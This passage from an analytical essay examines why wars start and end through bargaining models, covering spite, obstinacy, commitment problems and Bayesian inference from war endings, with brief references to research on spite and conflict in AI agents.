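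Still, a government can fear stopping first for more than one reason. Both sides may expect that whoever stops first will get worse terms, as in the five-year example. Or each may fear that an early offer will make it look close to giving up. Slantchev himself mentions this second reason as a possible source of such expectations. In that case, each government does have something to hide, namely how much longer it is prepared to fight.

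## Parties that value the fight itself

In the examples so far, both sides lose by fighting and would rather have the same terms without it. But sometimes people want something that no terms can give them. In Next Big Idea Club's *Why We Fight*, Christopher Blattman, a University of Chicago professor who studies gangs and civil wars, describes Chicago gang leaders who don't want a war because gunfights make it hard to sell drugs. They sometimes fight anyway because someone killed a brother or a best friend. Blattman told Thought Economics that people accept the losses of a war when it gives them something they couldn't get otherwise.

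### A negative cost of fighting

A's cost of fighting, cA, has two parts. Let kA be what A loses by fighting, such as soldiers and money, and let v be the value it places on the fight itself or on harming B. Then cA = kA − v. If v is smaller than kA, v only reduces A's cost, and A bargains exactly like a party that has less to lose. If v is larger than kA, the cost is negative and A gains from fighting whatever happens to the prize, which is a preference for conflict in the strict sense.

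Low costs and high stakes can't make a party value the fight itself. Suppose a war would cost A 5 million dollars. If the disputed province is worth 50 million, cA, the cost as a share of the province's value, is 0.1. If the province is worth 500 million, cA is 0.01. cA gets closer to zero as the province becomes more valuable, but never goes below zero. A party with great resolve may fight for years, but it wouldn't fight over a province it already held securely.

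People often confuse valuing a fight with placing a high value on what is at stake in it. In Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen*, Blattman counts both Vladimir Putin's pursuit of glory and the Ukrainians' refusal to give up their sovereignty as ideological reasons for war. But Russia could have left Ukraine its sovereignty without any fighting, so sovereignty was a high stake, whereas the glory Putin pursued may be available only through conquest.

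A wish to deter others is different from spite, which Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton define in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* as an intrinsic motivation to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions. Spite includes vengefulness, but not punishment carried out for its later effects. A state that punishes a raid only to discourage the next one would be content if the raids stopped on their own.

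### The range that remains

Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning and gains 0.05 from fighting, while B loses 0.10. Fighting is worth 0.65 to A, so A will accept any share above that. B will concede up to 0.70. The bargaining range is now 0.05 wide instead of 0.2, but they can still settle because B loses more from fighting than A gains, so B can offer A a large enough share to keep the peace.

The range disappears if A's gain from fighting is larger than B's loss. If A gained 0.12, it would want at least 0.72, and B would rather fight than give up that much. The range can also disappear because the prize is too small. If A has a 0.98 chance of winning and gains 0.05 from fighting, then fighting is worth 1.03 to it, more than the whole prize. B would give up the prize and up to 0.08 more to avoid the fight, so they could still settle if B had something else to offer. Otherwise, A will fight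 even when offered the whole prize.

Spite is a slightly different case, because a settlement can also harm B. Suppose A values each unit of B's losses at s units of its own gains. A settlement is then worth x − s(1 − x) to A, and war is worth p − kA − s(1 − p − kB), where kB is what B loses by fighting. A prefers the settlement if

x > p − (kA − s·kB)/(1 + s),

and the bargaining range is (kA + kB)/(1 + s) wide. If each side loses 0.1 by fighting and s is 3, A wants at least 0.65, and the range is again 0.05 wide. The range gets narrower as s rises but doesn't close, because A can satisfy its spite by taking more of the prize.

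If B is also spiteful and values A's losses at t, the width of the range is multiplied by (1 − st)/(1 + t). No range is left once st reaches 1, for example when each party cares as much about the other's losses as about its own gains. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, which discusses future AI systems, Clifton considers pure spite, where an agent cares only about making another worse off. He thinks such extremes are unlikely, and that milder spite matters mainly because it worsens the other causes of conflict.

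In the earlier example where A and B were both too optimistic, fighting cost them 0.1 each, and ten battles brought their beliefs close enough for a settlement. If A gains 0.05 from fighting instead, their estimates have to come within 0.05 of each other, which takes 70 battles. Similarly, attacking first had to raise A's chance of winning by more than 0.2 to rule out peace, but now any increase above 0.05 is enough. In both cases A's preference for conflict makes war longer or more likely, but A and B would have settled if not for their excessive optimism or the advantage of attacking first.

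Weisiger (2013), in *Logics of War*, rejects a love of fighting as a general explanation for war because people who fought for enjoyment would fight all the time. He also knows of no convincing case in the modern international system. Blattman argues similarly in an article for the Modern War Institute that prolonged violence is rare even though hatred is common. These are good arguments against preferences strong enough to close the bargaining range. They are weaker against milder preferences, since a state that gained 0.05 from every war could still live in peace for decades if its neighbours gave it slightly better terms.

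### Endings without a change of heart

A party that likes fighting can therefore stop for the same reasons as anyone else: it may get a good enough offer, or its losses may grow too large. Suppose A gets 0.15 from fighting and loses 0.10, then B acquires better weapons, which double A's losses. A now has a net loss of 0.05 from fighting and will accept 0.55 of the prize if its chance of winning is still 0.6. A hates B as much as before, but the war ends in a compromise after heavy losses, much like a war over hidden strength.

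B may also not know that A likes fighting. Suppose A either has a cost of 0.1, in which case it will accept 0.5, or gains 0.05 from fighting, in which case it wants 0.65. If B can make only one offer, it does best to offer 0.5 unless it is at least 75 percent sure that A likes fighting. If B offers 0.5 and A does like fighting, they fight. If B can make another offer after a round of fighting, it may go up to 0.65, and A will accept. This is still a problem of private information, and the fighting ends because B has learned how much A likes to fight.

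A party that likes fighting may want to hide this so that its neighbours don't arm or form alliances against it. In bargaining, though, it often wants others to believe that it likes fighting, as does a party that is only pretending. Acharya and Grillo (2015), in *War with Crazy Types*, study leaders who might be "crazy", meaning they always choose the more aggressive option whether or not it benefits them. In their simplest example, A can attack, B can surrender or retaliate, and A then chooses between an armistice and total war. If everyone knows that A is rational, A doesn't attack, because B would retaliate and A would have to accept an armistice that is worse for it than peace.

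Suppose that 10 out of every 1,000 leaders in A's position are crazy. B gets 1 by surrendering, 1.1 from an armistice and nothing from total war, so it will retaliate only if at least 10 out of 11 attackers are bluffing. In equilibrium, 100 of the 990 rational leaders also attack, so exactly 10 out of 11 attackers are bluffing, and B retaliates against 100 of the 110. War breaks out in 10 percent of disputes, although only 1 percent of the leaders are crazy. In about 91 of the 100 wars, A is rational and accepts an armistice.

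President Nixon called this approach his madman theory. In October 1969 he sent 18 bombers carrying nuclear weapons towards the Soviet Union, hoping its leaders would think he might use such weapons in Vietnam. In the example, though, a rational leader gains nothing on average from the bluff, because B retaliates often enough to cancel the benefit.

### Waiting for an obstinate opponent

In *Reasons for Peace*, Ramos-Mercado (2024) applies the same idea to the whole course of a war. The two sides know each other's strength, but each has a small chance of being obstinate. An obstinate party fights out of vengeance or ethnic hatred, demands the entire prize and never accepts less. A strategic party makes the same demand, because asking for less would show that it could be made to give in.

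In a simplified version without outright victories, suppose each side has a 5 percent chance of being obstinate, and each month of fighting A loses 0.05 and B, the weaker side, loses 0.10. A strategic A breaks even by holding out if B has a 5 percent chance of giving in each month. B loses twice as much, so it needs A to have a 10 percent chance of giving in.

As the months pass, each side becomes more convinced that the other is obstinate. At these rates, B would be certain about A after 30 months, but A would take 60 months to become certain about B. They have to become certain at the same time, because a strategic party that knew it faced an obstinate opponent would give in at once. That can happen only if many strategic Bs give in before the war starts. In equilibrium, B does so 78 percent of the time, so a B that fights has a 22 percent chance of being obstinate.

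If neither side gives in at the start, the war lasts up to 30 months, or longer if both are obstinate. About 74 percent of these wars are between two strategic parties, neither of which hates the other. In about two thirds of them, the stronger side gives in, because the weaker side will bear its heavier losses only if the stronger side is likely to give in soon. Ramos-Mercado thinks this helps explain how North Vietnam and the Taliban got what they wanted from the United States without defeating it militarily.

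In the full model, this waiting can end with news from the battlefield that fighting has destroyed part of the prize, which leaves less to gain by holding out. One side may then give in immediately. Otherwise the waiting resumes, with concessions coming faster. In the simplified version, they come twice as fast if half the prize is gone. Ceasefires slow concessions. If a mediator halved both sides' monthly losses, each side would be half as likely to give in at any moment, and the war could last 60 months.

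Ramos-Mercado tests some of this on 92 wars between 1823 and 2003. He finds that days without major battles tend to precede more fighting, as the model predicts. To separate cause from correlation, he uses changes in population and in steel and energy production to predict when the sides paused or negotiated. The estimated effects then become orders of magnitude larger, which makes them harder to believe, since losing steel production could affect the length of a war in many other ways.

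The data don't measure vengeance or hatred. The paper's case for including them rests largely on wars in which one side has at least ten times the other's military capacity, because it considers anyone unlikely to be mistaken about who is stronger. But the paper gives incompatible figures for how common these wars are. It puts them at 25 percent of all wars in one place, but elsewhere it says that their share fell from 35 to 23 percent after 1914, and also that it rose from 18 to 29 percent. Hidden resolve could also explain such wars.

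### Believing that the opponent loves war

In Ramos-Mercado's model, a party that is sure its opponent will never compromise gives up. Weisiger predicts that such a party may instead refuse any settlement. In what he calls the *dispositional commitment problem*, one side believes that its opponent is aggressive by nature and would break any agreement as soon as it could, so it fights until it can replace the opponent's government or remake its society.

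He argues that this belief usually starts with a misunderstanding. A attacks because it is declining and fears what B will do once B is stronger. B never intended to do what A fears, so A's explanation sounds like an excuse, and B looks for the real reason in A's character. Suppose one leader in a hundred loves war, and such leaders are a hundred times as likely as others to launch an attack that seems to have no good reason. After such an attack, B should put the chance that A loves war at about 50%.

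Suspecting that the other side loves war can be enough to rule out every settlement. Suppose A and B are fighting over a prize worth 1, A has a 0.6 chance of winning, and fighting to the finish costs each side 0.1. Fighting is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, so A would rather fight than leave B more than 0.5. Suppose also that B sees a 0.5 chance that A loves war, in which case A would attack again later and leave B with nothing. The best possible peace is then worth only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to B, so B fights on, even though both sides in fact have ordinary costs and agree about who is stronger.

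For this to happen, B must hold the quite extreme belief that A will attack again whatever it gets. If B thought that A merely gained 0.05 from fighting, it could keep A at peace by giving it slightly more than 0.65. Weisiger accepts that such beliefs are rare. He counts only four wars between states since 1816 in which one side sincerely demanded unconditional surrender, meaning that it kept to the demand despite heavy losses and uncertain victory. The four include the Second World War in Europe and in the Pacific.

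Ramos-Mercado and Weisiger make opposite predictions because they assume different things about what a concession achieves. In Ramos-Mercado's model, an obstinate party wants the prize and stops fighting once it has it. In Weisiger's account, B expects that handing over the prize would only give A time to prepare another attack.

### Offering everything

To find out which kind of opponent it faces, a party can offer A everything A is fighting for and see if A stops. If fighting has a positive cost for A, A should accept a total concession it can rely on, because fighting can't be worth more than the whole prize minus that cost. An observer can apply this test without knowing A's chance of winning. If A refuses, it can't be holding out for a larger share, because it has already been offered everything.

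If A does stop, this shows very little. With a 0.6 chance of winning, A would refuse the whole prize only if it gained more than 0.4 from fighting. If it gained only 0.05, it would accept, as would many parties that seem impossible to bargain with. The stubborn types in Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000), on which Ramos-Mercado based his model, reject anything less than their demand but accept any offer that meets it. Clifton describes an "unforgiving" agent that would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Such an agent could fight forever over a small difference but stop once its opponent gave in.

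A smaller offer could detect a weaker preference for conflict. If A has a 0.6 chance of winning and fighting itself is a burden to it, A should prefer 0.62 of the prize to fighting on. But the observer would need a very good estimate of A's chances, and A might refuse 0.62 because it expects to get 0.7 next month.

Refusing an offer of everything is more revealing, though A may have ordinary reasons for it. In the earlier two-day example, A would have attacked even if B had offered both days' prizes, because B would have been strong enough on the second day to take back much of that day's prize.

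A may also doubt that the offer is real. If fighting is worth 0.3 to B, B has no obvious reason to give up the whole prize, and A may suspect that B is stalling. Suppose fighting on is worth 0.5 to A, and A would end up with 0.2 if it stopped and the offer was a trick. A should then stop only if it thinks the offer is more than 37.5 percent likely to be genuine. A moderate offer might be easier to believe. If A does believe that B is desperate enough to give up everything, A may start to want more than it was originally fighting for. An observer could also be wrong about what A originally wanted, as in wars where one side hides its desire for conquest.

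Accepting an offer can also reveal weakness, which is why the weak rebels in Fearon's model refused good ones.

Finally, A may care about its reputation. Suppose it has a 0.95 chance of winning and a cost of 0.1, so that fighting is worth 0.85. If three other neighbours are watching, and each would later concede an extra 0.06 to A if it had crushed B, fighting is worth 1.03. A will then refuse the whole prize even though it dislikes fighting. Macé and colleagues distinguish this kind of punishment from vengeance, but say that good tests for telling them apart have yet to be developed. The two may also be related. According to a review of psychological research that Macé and colleagues cite, people often take revenge in ways that make no sense as deterrence, perhaps because a habit that once deterred others has spread to situations where it no longer does.

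A refusal is much stronger evidence if B has already handed over the prize and can't rebuild its forces, and if nobody else will find out what A does next. If A then keeps attacking at a material loss to itself, it probably values the fight or the harm. Governments hardly ever fight under these conditions, because in most wars someone else is watching and the defeated side may recover. An experimenter could create these conditions for AI agents.

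## What an ending can show about the cause

An experimenter could control what each party knows and what offers it gets. Someone studying a real war usually has to work backwards from an ending that nobody arranged as a test. It is tempting to reason like this:

1. An obstacle to a settlement caused the fighting.
2. Removing that obstacle ends the fighting.
3. The fighting ended after the parties' beliefs had converged.
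4. Therefore, the obstacle was private information.

The second premise is close to the standard of coherence that Leventoğlu and Slantchev drew from Blainey.

### Where the argument fails

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose A attacked because B's army was growing, and stopped once it had burned down B's arms factories. Over the same months, each side learned a lot about the other from the battles. Their beliefs converged before the fighting ended, but the fighting ended because A had destroyed the factories. To rule out this kind of explanation, one would have to know that nothing else important had changed, and in most wars a lot does.

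Convergence is also weak evidence because it happens in nearly any long war, whatever the cause. In Weisiger's account of the Paraguayan War of the 1860s, the Paraguayan ruler Francisco Solano López attacked Brazil and Argentina because he feared that his country would decline as they grew stronger. He became more willing to negotiate after repeated defeats showed him that he couldn't win the large victories he needed to prevent that decline. A leader in a war over hidden strength would also have become readier to settle after learning from the fighting, but if Weisiger is right, the cause of this war was a commitment problem.

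Sometimes neither label is enough. In *Civil war termination*, Fearon and Laitin (2008) model a government and rebels who could agree to share power, but who expect one side to seize all of it soon afterwards and eliminate the other, for instance by killing or imprisoning its leaders. Suppose the eliminated side loses 1 unit a month from then on, and the winner loses almost nothing by eliminating it. While they fight, each side loses 0.3 units a month, and in 90 percent of months neither side wins. Another month of war therefore means a combined loss of 0.6 units, but it has a 90 percent chance of delaying one side's elimination by a month, which avoids an average loss of 0.9 units. So they fight for ten months on average, though neither has anything to learn.

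Power-sharing can last if eliminating the loser would be too difficult for the winner. Fearon and Laitin suggest a variant in which the government doesn't know at first how difficult this would be. The longer the rebels survive, the more the government doubts it can ever eliminate them, until it is willing to share power. An observer would see the government's beliefs change and peace follow. But the war also depended on neither side being able to make a believable promise not to try to eliminate the other. The sides could have shared power from the start if they could have made such promises, or if the government had known how hard the rebels were to eliminate.

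### Signs on which the causes differ

A better approach is to work out what we would expect to see under each cause, and then look for the signs that differ between causes. The table below does this for the models in the earlier sections. It assumes that only one cause is at work and that the parties believe any information disclosed to them.

| Cause | After disclosure | Path of offers | Timing of settlement | Response to a total concession | Renewed fighting after a deal |
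|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden costs | They settle | Rises quickly, unless each side waits for the other to give in | Within days if offers are frequent, later if both sides wait | Accepts | Unlikely unless costs change |
| Hidden strength | They settle | Rises slowly, or stays flat and then jumps | Often at the very start or after a long war | Accepts | Unlikely unless strength changes |
| Shifting power | They fight on | No credible offer is good enough | When the shift is over or no longer worth preventing | May refuse, because the opponent could take it back | Likely if power is still shifting |
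| Several equilibria | They fight on | Extreme demands, then sudden agreement | Whenever both sides expect it | Accepts | Unlikely while both sides expect peace |
| Preference for conflict | They fight on, unless the preference was the secret | Only unusually good offers can work, if any can | When losses rise or terms improve enough | Refuses only if it gains a lot from fighting | Likely if fighting becomes cheaper |

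No single column separates all five causes. A long war with extreme demands and a sudden agreement could come from hidden strength or from multiple equilibria, and a disclosure halfway through would help tell them apart. If a party refuses a total concession, it would help to know whether that party still refuses when its opponent can't rebuild.

A government that massacres surrendered rebels may hate them, but the massacre alone doesn't show that it does. In Fearon and Laitin's model, the winner eliminates the loser out of prudence, because the loser can't credibly promise not to rebel again.

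Weisiger proposes the intensity of the fighting as another sign of a war's cause. If the parties are fighting because they disagree about strength or resolve, they should learn quickly from frequent, deadly battles, so the war can be long or intense but shouldn't be both. A war over a commitment problem can be both, because even a major battle may not reduce the chance of the decline that one side fears. A long, intense war is therefore evidence against private information as the main cause.

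This depends on new secrets not replacing the old ones. Weisiger accepts that wars create new secrets, such as Britain's development of the tank in the First World War, but argues that they would have to be good news far more often than chance allows to offset all the disappointments on the battlefield. This seems right for most secrets about strength. It is less convincing for secrets that fighting doesn't reveal well, such as how much territory a government wants, which Spaniel and Bils studied.

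### How much to infer from one ending

Most of these signs only make one cause more or less likely. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. One multiplies the initial probability of each cause by the chance that it would have led to what happened, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose an observer thinks a conflict has a 0.5 chance of being caused by private information, a 0.3 chance of being caused by a commitment problem, and a 0.2 chance of being caused by a preference for conflict. A neutral party then discloses each side's strength and costs, and both sides believe the disclosure. The chance that they stop fighting within a month is 0.8 if the cause is private information, 0.2 if it is a commitment problem, and 0.1 if it is a preference for conflict. These numbers are illustrative.

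Of 1,000 such conflicts, 480 would stop: 400 caused by private information, 60 by commitment problems, and 20 by a preference for conflict. An observer who sees the parties stop should therefore raise the probability of private information from 0.5 to 0.83, and lower the probabilities of the other two causes to 0.13 and 0.04.

The other 520 conflicts would continue. Of these, 100 are over private information, 240 over commitment problems and 180 over a preference for conflict, so if the parties fight on, the probabilities of the three causes become 0.19, 0.46 and 0.35. Continued fighting is strong evidence against private information, but it barely helps distinguish between the other two causes. A commitment problem was 1.5 times as likely as a preference for conflict before the disclosure and is 1.33 times as likely after it. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from continued fighting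 that the parties must like to fight, because a commitment problem is still more likely.

The observer needs a different kind of evidence to separate those two causes. Suppose an outside power offers to enforce any deal, and the chance that the parties stop is 0.3 if the cause is private information, 0.8 if it is a commitment problem and 0.1 if it is a preference for conflict. Of the 520 conflicts that continued, 240 would now stop, of which 30 were caused by private information, 192 by a commitment problem and 18 by a preference for conflict. If the parties stop, the probability of a commitment problem therefore rises from 0.46 to 0.80.

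The results also depend on whether the disclosure covered what was hidden. A disclosure might describe both armies accurately but not how badly one government wants a province. If this omission lowered the chance of stopping a conflict caused by private information from 0.8 to 0.4, continued fighting would reduce the probability that private information was the cause only from 0.5 to 0.42.

The parties might also stop for some unrelated reason. If something else ends 30 percent of the conflicts that the disclosure doesn't, another 156 of the 1,000 conflicts will stop, and the probability that private information caused a conflict that stopped falls from 0.83 to 0.68. At 60 percent, it falls to 0.58, not much higher than the 0.5 the observer started with. Something else is more likely to end the fighting when the wait after the disclosure is longer, so an ending two years later is much weaker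 evidence than one in the same month.

### Endings that look like learning

Exhaustion is one such reason. A historian of the twelve-battle war in Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model would see heavy fighting followed by a settlement, as in a war over hidden strength. One way to distinguish the two would be to restore what both sides had lost. They should start fighting again if they had stopped from exhaustion, but not if they had come to agree about their chances. Nobody can do this with a real war, though it may be possible with a paused conflict between AI agents.

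A party can also become weaker during the war, which is easy to confuse with discovering that it was weak all along. South Africa had supported the rebel group RENAMO in Mozambique, but this support dried up as apartheid ended. According to Fearon and Laitin, RENAMO's leaders recognized their weakness and called on the United Nations to monitor a settlement, and the war ended in 1992. Their estimate of their own strength must have fallen shortly before the deal, but it may have been accurate both before and after it fell.

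Endings of this kind seem to be common. Fearon and Laitin examined 30 civil wars chosen at random from those since the mid-1950s. They judged that a change in foreign support for one side had helped to end 15 of the 23 wars that were over. In most of these cases, the foreign government changed its support for reasons that had little to do with how the war was going. Egypt, for example, pulled its troops out of North Yemen in 1967 because it had just fought a war with Israel.

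The figure of 15 may be too high. A research assistant who read the accounts of all the wars on the list found that changes in foreign support had significantly influenced only 35 percent of the endings. Hindsight may also make it too easy to identify the event that ended a war. But even at 35 percent, an observer who treats every settlement as the result of learning will often be wrong.

The collapse of one side can look like a settlement too. Scholars usually record the Guatemalan civil war as ending in a negotiated agreement, because the parties signed a peace deal after talks sponsored by the United Nations. But Fearon and Laitin point out that the army had almost completely crushed the guerrillas, who got only minor concessions. Conversely, Nigeria defeated the Biafran secessionists outright in 1970 but offered them generous terms, which probably helped persuade their officers not to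 continue as guerrillas. Whether the parties signed an agreement is therefore a poor guide to whether both could have fought on.

A new leader may end a war because he cares less about its aims, or because he doesn't share his predecessor's fear of losing office. Weisiger notes that two revolutions preceded Russia's withdrawal from the First World War, and that the change from Truman to Eisenhower arguably hastened the end of the Korean War. An observer who compared a government's views before and after such a change might mistake the change of leaders for learning.

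Information can help bring about these endings even if the two sides weren't fighting because they misjudged each other. In Weisiger's account, leaders sometimes fight for their own benefit and hide from their citizens how badly the war is going. Defeats gradually make these leaders' claims harder to believe, until citizens or other politicians force a settlement or remove them. Peace then comes because the public learns the truth, though the two governments may have understood each other perfectly from the start.

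Outsiders can also stop a war without changing what either side believes. In 2004 the United Nations sent 5,650 troops to Burundi, authorized to use force, and they deterred militias from disrupting the political process. Fearon and Laitin see no good reason to think the war would have ended without them. The peace is good evidence that outside troops can solve or suppress a commitment problem, but it doesn't show that a commitment problem started the war. The same troops could have stopped sides that were fighting because they didn't know each other's strength.

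A deadline can produce a sudden agreement after months of refused offers. Suppose a donor will pay for rebuilding only if the parties sign by 31 December. Each side may hold out for better terms until the last week and then sign, whatever it has learned. If the donor extended the deadline to March and the parties then waited until March, the deadline would explain the agreement better than anything one side had learned from the final refusals.

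### When researchers combine different conflicts

A single ending can be misread in many ways. Tracking how the settlement hazard changes over time across many conflicts can also mislead, because some conflicts are easier to settle than others.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 conflicts are easy to settle and each end at a constant rate of 1 a year, while the other 500 are hard to settle and each end at a constant rate of 0.1 a year. About 63 percent of the easy conflicts and 10 percent of the hard ones end in the first year. The average rate for all 1,000 is 0.55 at the start. After three years, about 25 easy conflicts and 370 hard ones are still going on, and their average rate is about 0.16. The average has fallen by more than two thirds, although no conflict has become harder to settle.

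*Heterogeneity's Ruses* (Vaupel and Yashin 1985) gives a similar example about released prisoners, who are less likely to return to crime the longer they have been out. Each prisoner's risk may fall with time, or there may be a "reformed" group and an "incorrigible" group, each with a constant risk. In that case, the overall rate falls because the incorrigible prisoners leave the sample first. In political science, *Modeling Duration Dependence* (Zorn 2000) calls a change in the hazard "spurious" if it comes from unobserved differences between cases, and "true" if it comes from the process itself.

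*How different are the correlates of onset and continuation of civil wars?* (Bleaney and Dimico, 2011) reports that civil wars are more likely to stop in their first year than later. This could be because fighting makes peace harder, or because the wars that are easier to end finish first. A mixture of easy and hard conflicts could therefore produce the same falling chance of peace that Wolford and colleagues found in their model, even if fighting did not make peace harder.

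A mixture of conflicts can also produce a U-shaped hazard, which Fearon and Jin's model predicts for wars over hidden information. Suppose half of all conflicts end at a constant rate of 1 a year. In the other half, the parties wear each other out, so the rate starts at zero and rises by 0.1 every year. The average rate among conflicts still under way is 0.50 at the start, 0.31 after two years and 0.51 after five. Neither group has a U-shaped hazard on its own, and the later rise comes from exhaustion, so it doesn't require the parties to learn anything.

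Offers can be misread in the same way. Vaupel and Yashin imagine a market where the price of tomatoes falls during the day because the best ones sell first. An anthropologist sees the price fall and wrongly concludes that the tomatoes are going bad. Similarly, if weak rebels settle early on poor terms and strong rebels settle late on good ones, longer wars will end on better terms for the rebels. Governments may then seem to raise their offers during a war, even if each government made only one serious offer and never changed it.

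Weisiger expects wars caused by hidden information to end sooner when the fighting is intense, but some wars caused by commitment problems are both intense and long. If researchers analyse the two kinds together, the long wars may hide the effect of intensity on wars caused by hidden information.

Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing conflicts that are alike in ways they can measure. Zorn's method lets them test whether a measured factor, such as the type of government, changes how the hazard rises or falls. But it can't fully correct for unmeasured differences, and hidden strength is hard to measure. A record of how one government's offers and private estimates changed during a war may therefore be more informative than the hazard for many wars.

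### What starts a war and what keeps it going

Even a correct explanation of why a war ended may not explain why it began. The ending is evidence about what was still preventing a settlement, and that may have changed since the war began. In Fearon and Laitin's account of the wars in Congo, President Mobutu's rapacious and incompetent rule easily explains why the fighting started. But he fell in 1997 and the war went on, largely because neighbouring states were competing for the country's diamonds and metals. A settlement between those states would show what had kept the war going, but very little about why people had rebelled against Mobutu.

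Fighting can create the second obstacle. An attack may convince the defender that the attacker will never keep a promise, even if the attack began over something else. Or a war may begin because both sides are too optimistic and continue because the fighting has shifted the balance of power. In such cases, disclosing the truth beforehand might have prevented the war, but disclosing it a year later would not end it. Continued fighting after disclosure is therefore much better evidence about why the war is continuing than about why it started. The probabilities in the Bayesian example apply to the start of the war only if the cause has stayed the same.

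It is hard to know how often the cause changes. Bleaney and Dimico observe that researchers usually study the onset and continuation of civil wars entirely separately, although theory implies only that the two may differ. They instead start by assuming that each factor affects both in the same way, and look for evidence against this. They find a clear difference for anocracy, a form of government between democracy and autocracy. Anocracy makes civil war more likely to start but doesn't seem to affect whether a war continues. Country size and mountainous terrain appear to affect both onset and continuation.

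These results depend heavily on the starting assumption. When Bleaney and Dimico analyse continuation on its own, almost no factor is statistically significant, because there are too few wars to estimate the effects precisely. The study could therefore have missed many differences between the factors that affect onset and those that affect continuation. A factor such as mountainous terrain could also affect both for different reasons, by encouraging rebels to start a war and later by making it hard for the army to find them.

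The First World War shows why it matters whether an explanation covers a war's outbreak or its duration. Some scholars argue that governments went to war in 1914 because they all expected to win by Christmas. Weisiger considers the war's continuation long after Christmas a central weakness of this explanation. It is a weakness if optimism is supposed to explain all four years. But optimism could have caused the outbreak while something else kept the war going. In that case, the best evidence about the outbreak would be what the governments privately expected in the summer of 1914, and the armistice of 1918 would be of little help.

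## What the record of wars shows

Most single wars fit more than one explanation, but the explanations predict different patterns across many wars. If the parties learn what they need to know by fighting, wars over hidden information should usually end by agreement, and fairly soon. A government fighting to prevent its own decline should hold out until it has won a large victory or can no longer hope for one. Weisiger built *Logics of War* around this difference, arguing that each cause of war is resolved in its own way and that this explains why a few wars are so much worse than the rest.

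By his count, only 10 percent of wars between states in the past two centuries were intense and lasted more than a year, but they caused 86 percent of the battle deaths. The 43 percent that were short and less intense caused 2 percent.

### Shifts in power before a war

Nobody has recorded how much each government feared decline, so Weisiger uses changes in power before the war as a proxy. His main sample has 103 wars since the Napoleonic period, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He measures power with an index that combines the size of the army, military spending, total and urban population, iron and steel production, and energy use. He then calculates how much the ratio of the two sides' power changed in the ten years before the war. If A began that decade twice as powerful as B and B had caught up by the end, the shift is 0.5. The median shift in the sample is 0.24, roughly equivalent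 to A's advantage shrinking from 2:1 to 3:2.

Larger shifts were associated with longer wars, more battle deaths and more government spending. The table gives Weisiger's predictions for otherwise typical wars. A small shift is at the 10th percentile of his sample and a large one at the 90th.

| Prediction | Small shift | Large shift |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of war | Under 2 months | About 6 months |
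| Wars lasting more than a year | About 6% | More than a third |
| Wars killing more than 100,000 soldiers | Well under 1% | About 10% |
| Chance that the war ends in conquest | Just over 5% | More than 50% |

These differences are large, and the link between the shift and a war's length and deaths holds when Weisiger changes the list of wars or measures the shift over five years instead of ten. If the analysis leaves out all other factors, such as terrain and the balance of power, larger shifts still go with longer and deadlier wars, but the link is not statistically significant.

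The last row of the table is the most useful for inferring causes from endings. Weisiger counts a war as ending in conquest if one side could no longer organize resistance, and as ending in settlement otherwise. On his main count, 28 of the 103 wars ended in conquest. The number ranges from 21 to 35, depending on how one classifies cases such as Japan's surrender in 1945 and the Falklands War. After a small shift, the typical war reached a settlement in about three months. After a large shift, fewer than a quarter settled within two years, but conquest tended to come sooner.

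Weisiger expected both results. A government that fears decline needs a big victory, so it turns down modest terms and takes military risks that may bring quick success or collapse. After a large shift, one side was also more likely to try to win by a fast strike into the enemy's rear, with the predicted chance rising from about 5 to about 35 percent.

The proxy picks out some wars in which leaders clearly feared decline. The Paraguayan War, the war between Germany and the Soviet Union, and the Iran-Iraq War all had shifts in the top quarter of the sample. But it misses the Crimean War, in which Britain feared what Russia would gain by taking Constantinople, because the index could not measure a gain Russia had not yet made. The war between Vietnam and Cambodia scores high, although Weisiger found no clear evidence that either side worried about decline.

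Mistakes like these would normally make a real link look weaker, so they don't explain the result. It is a bigger problem if the proxy also measures something else. When power has changed quickly, the two sides seem more likely to disagree about who is stronger, and this could make a war worse. Weisiger sees no reason other than fear of decline why shifts in power before a war should have that effect. Japan's decade of military reform before 1904 shifted the balance of power, but Russian leaders failed to see the reform. A large shift may therefore be a sign of hidden strength as well as fear of decline, and Fearon and Jin showed that hidden strength can cause long wars too.

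The higher rate of conquest gives some reason to prefer Weisiger's explanation, because misjudging an enemy doesn't by itself create a need for a decisive victory. However, some of the largest shifts came from revolutions and purges, and a country going through one may be easier to conquer.

The statistics provide less evidence about learning. Weisiger expected intense fighting to bring earlier settlements in wars over hidden information, but across all the wars he found no clear link between intensity and the speed of settlement. He attributes this to the mixture of causes in the sample, and the pattern he expected appears when he lets the effect of intensity vary with the size of the shift. By his estimates, doubling the rate of battle deaths speeds up settlement by about a fifth when the shift is fairly small and slows it by about an eighth when the shift is fairly large. But neither of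 the two estimates behind this pattern is significant at the usual 5 percent level, so the pattern could be due to chance.

There is even less evidence about a preference for conflict. The closest measure in Weisiger's data is whether the two sides belonged to different civilizations, which might go with greater hostility. Wars between civilizations killed more people but were not slower to reach a settlement. The extra deaths came in wars that ended in conquest. This counts a little against the idea that hostility keeps governments from making deals, but belonging to different civilizations is a very rough measure of hostility.

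### What leaders believed in four wars

Weisiger also studied individual wars to find out whether leaders fought for the reasons his statistics suggest. He picked three at random, including the Paraguayan War and a little-known war between Britain and Iran. He chose others, such as the Gulf War of 1991, because readers would know them.

The Gulf War is his main example of a war over hidden information. A week before Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, Saddam Hussein told the American ambassador that her society "cannot accept 10,000 dead in one battle". He expected Saudi Arabia to refuse to host American troops. If war came anyway, he expected his army, the fourth largest in the world, to inflict more losses than the American public would tolerate.

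American leaders had also expected heavy casualties at first. Then they discovered that the desert west of Kuwait was firm enough for tanks, so their forces could go around the Iraqi defences. By January 1991, President George H. W. Bush was working from military estimates of fewer than 2,000 casualties. He couldn't easily convince Saddam that he was ready to fight, especially while members of Congress were publicly arguing against going to war.

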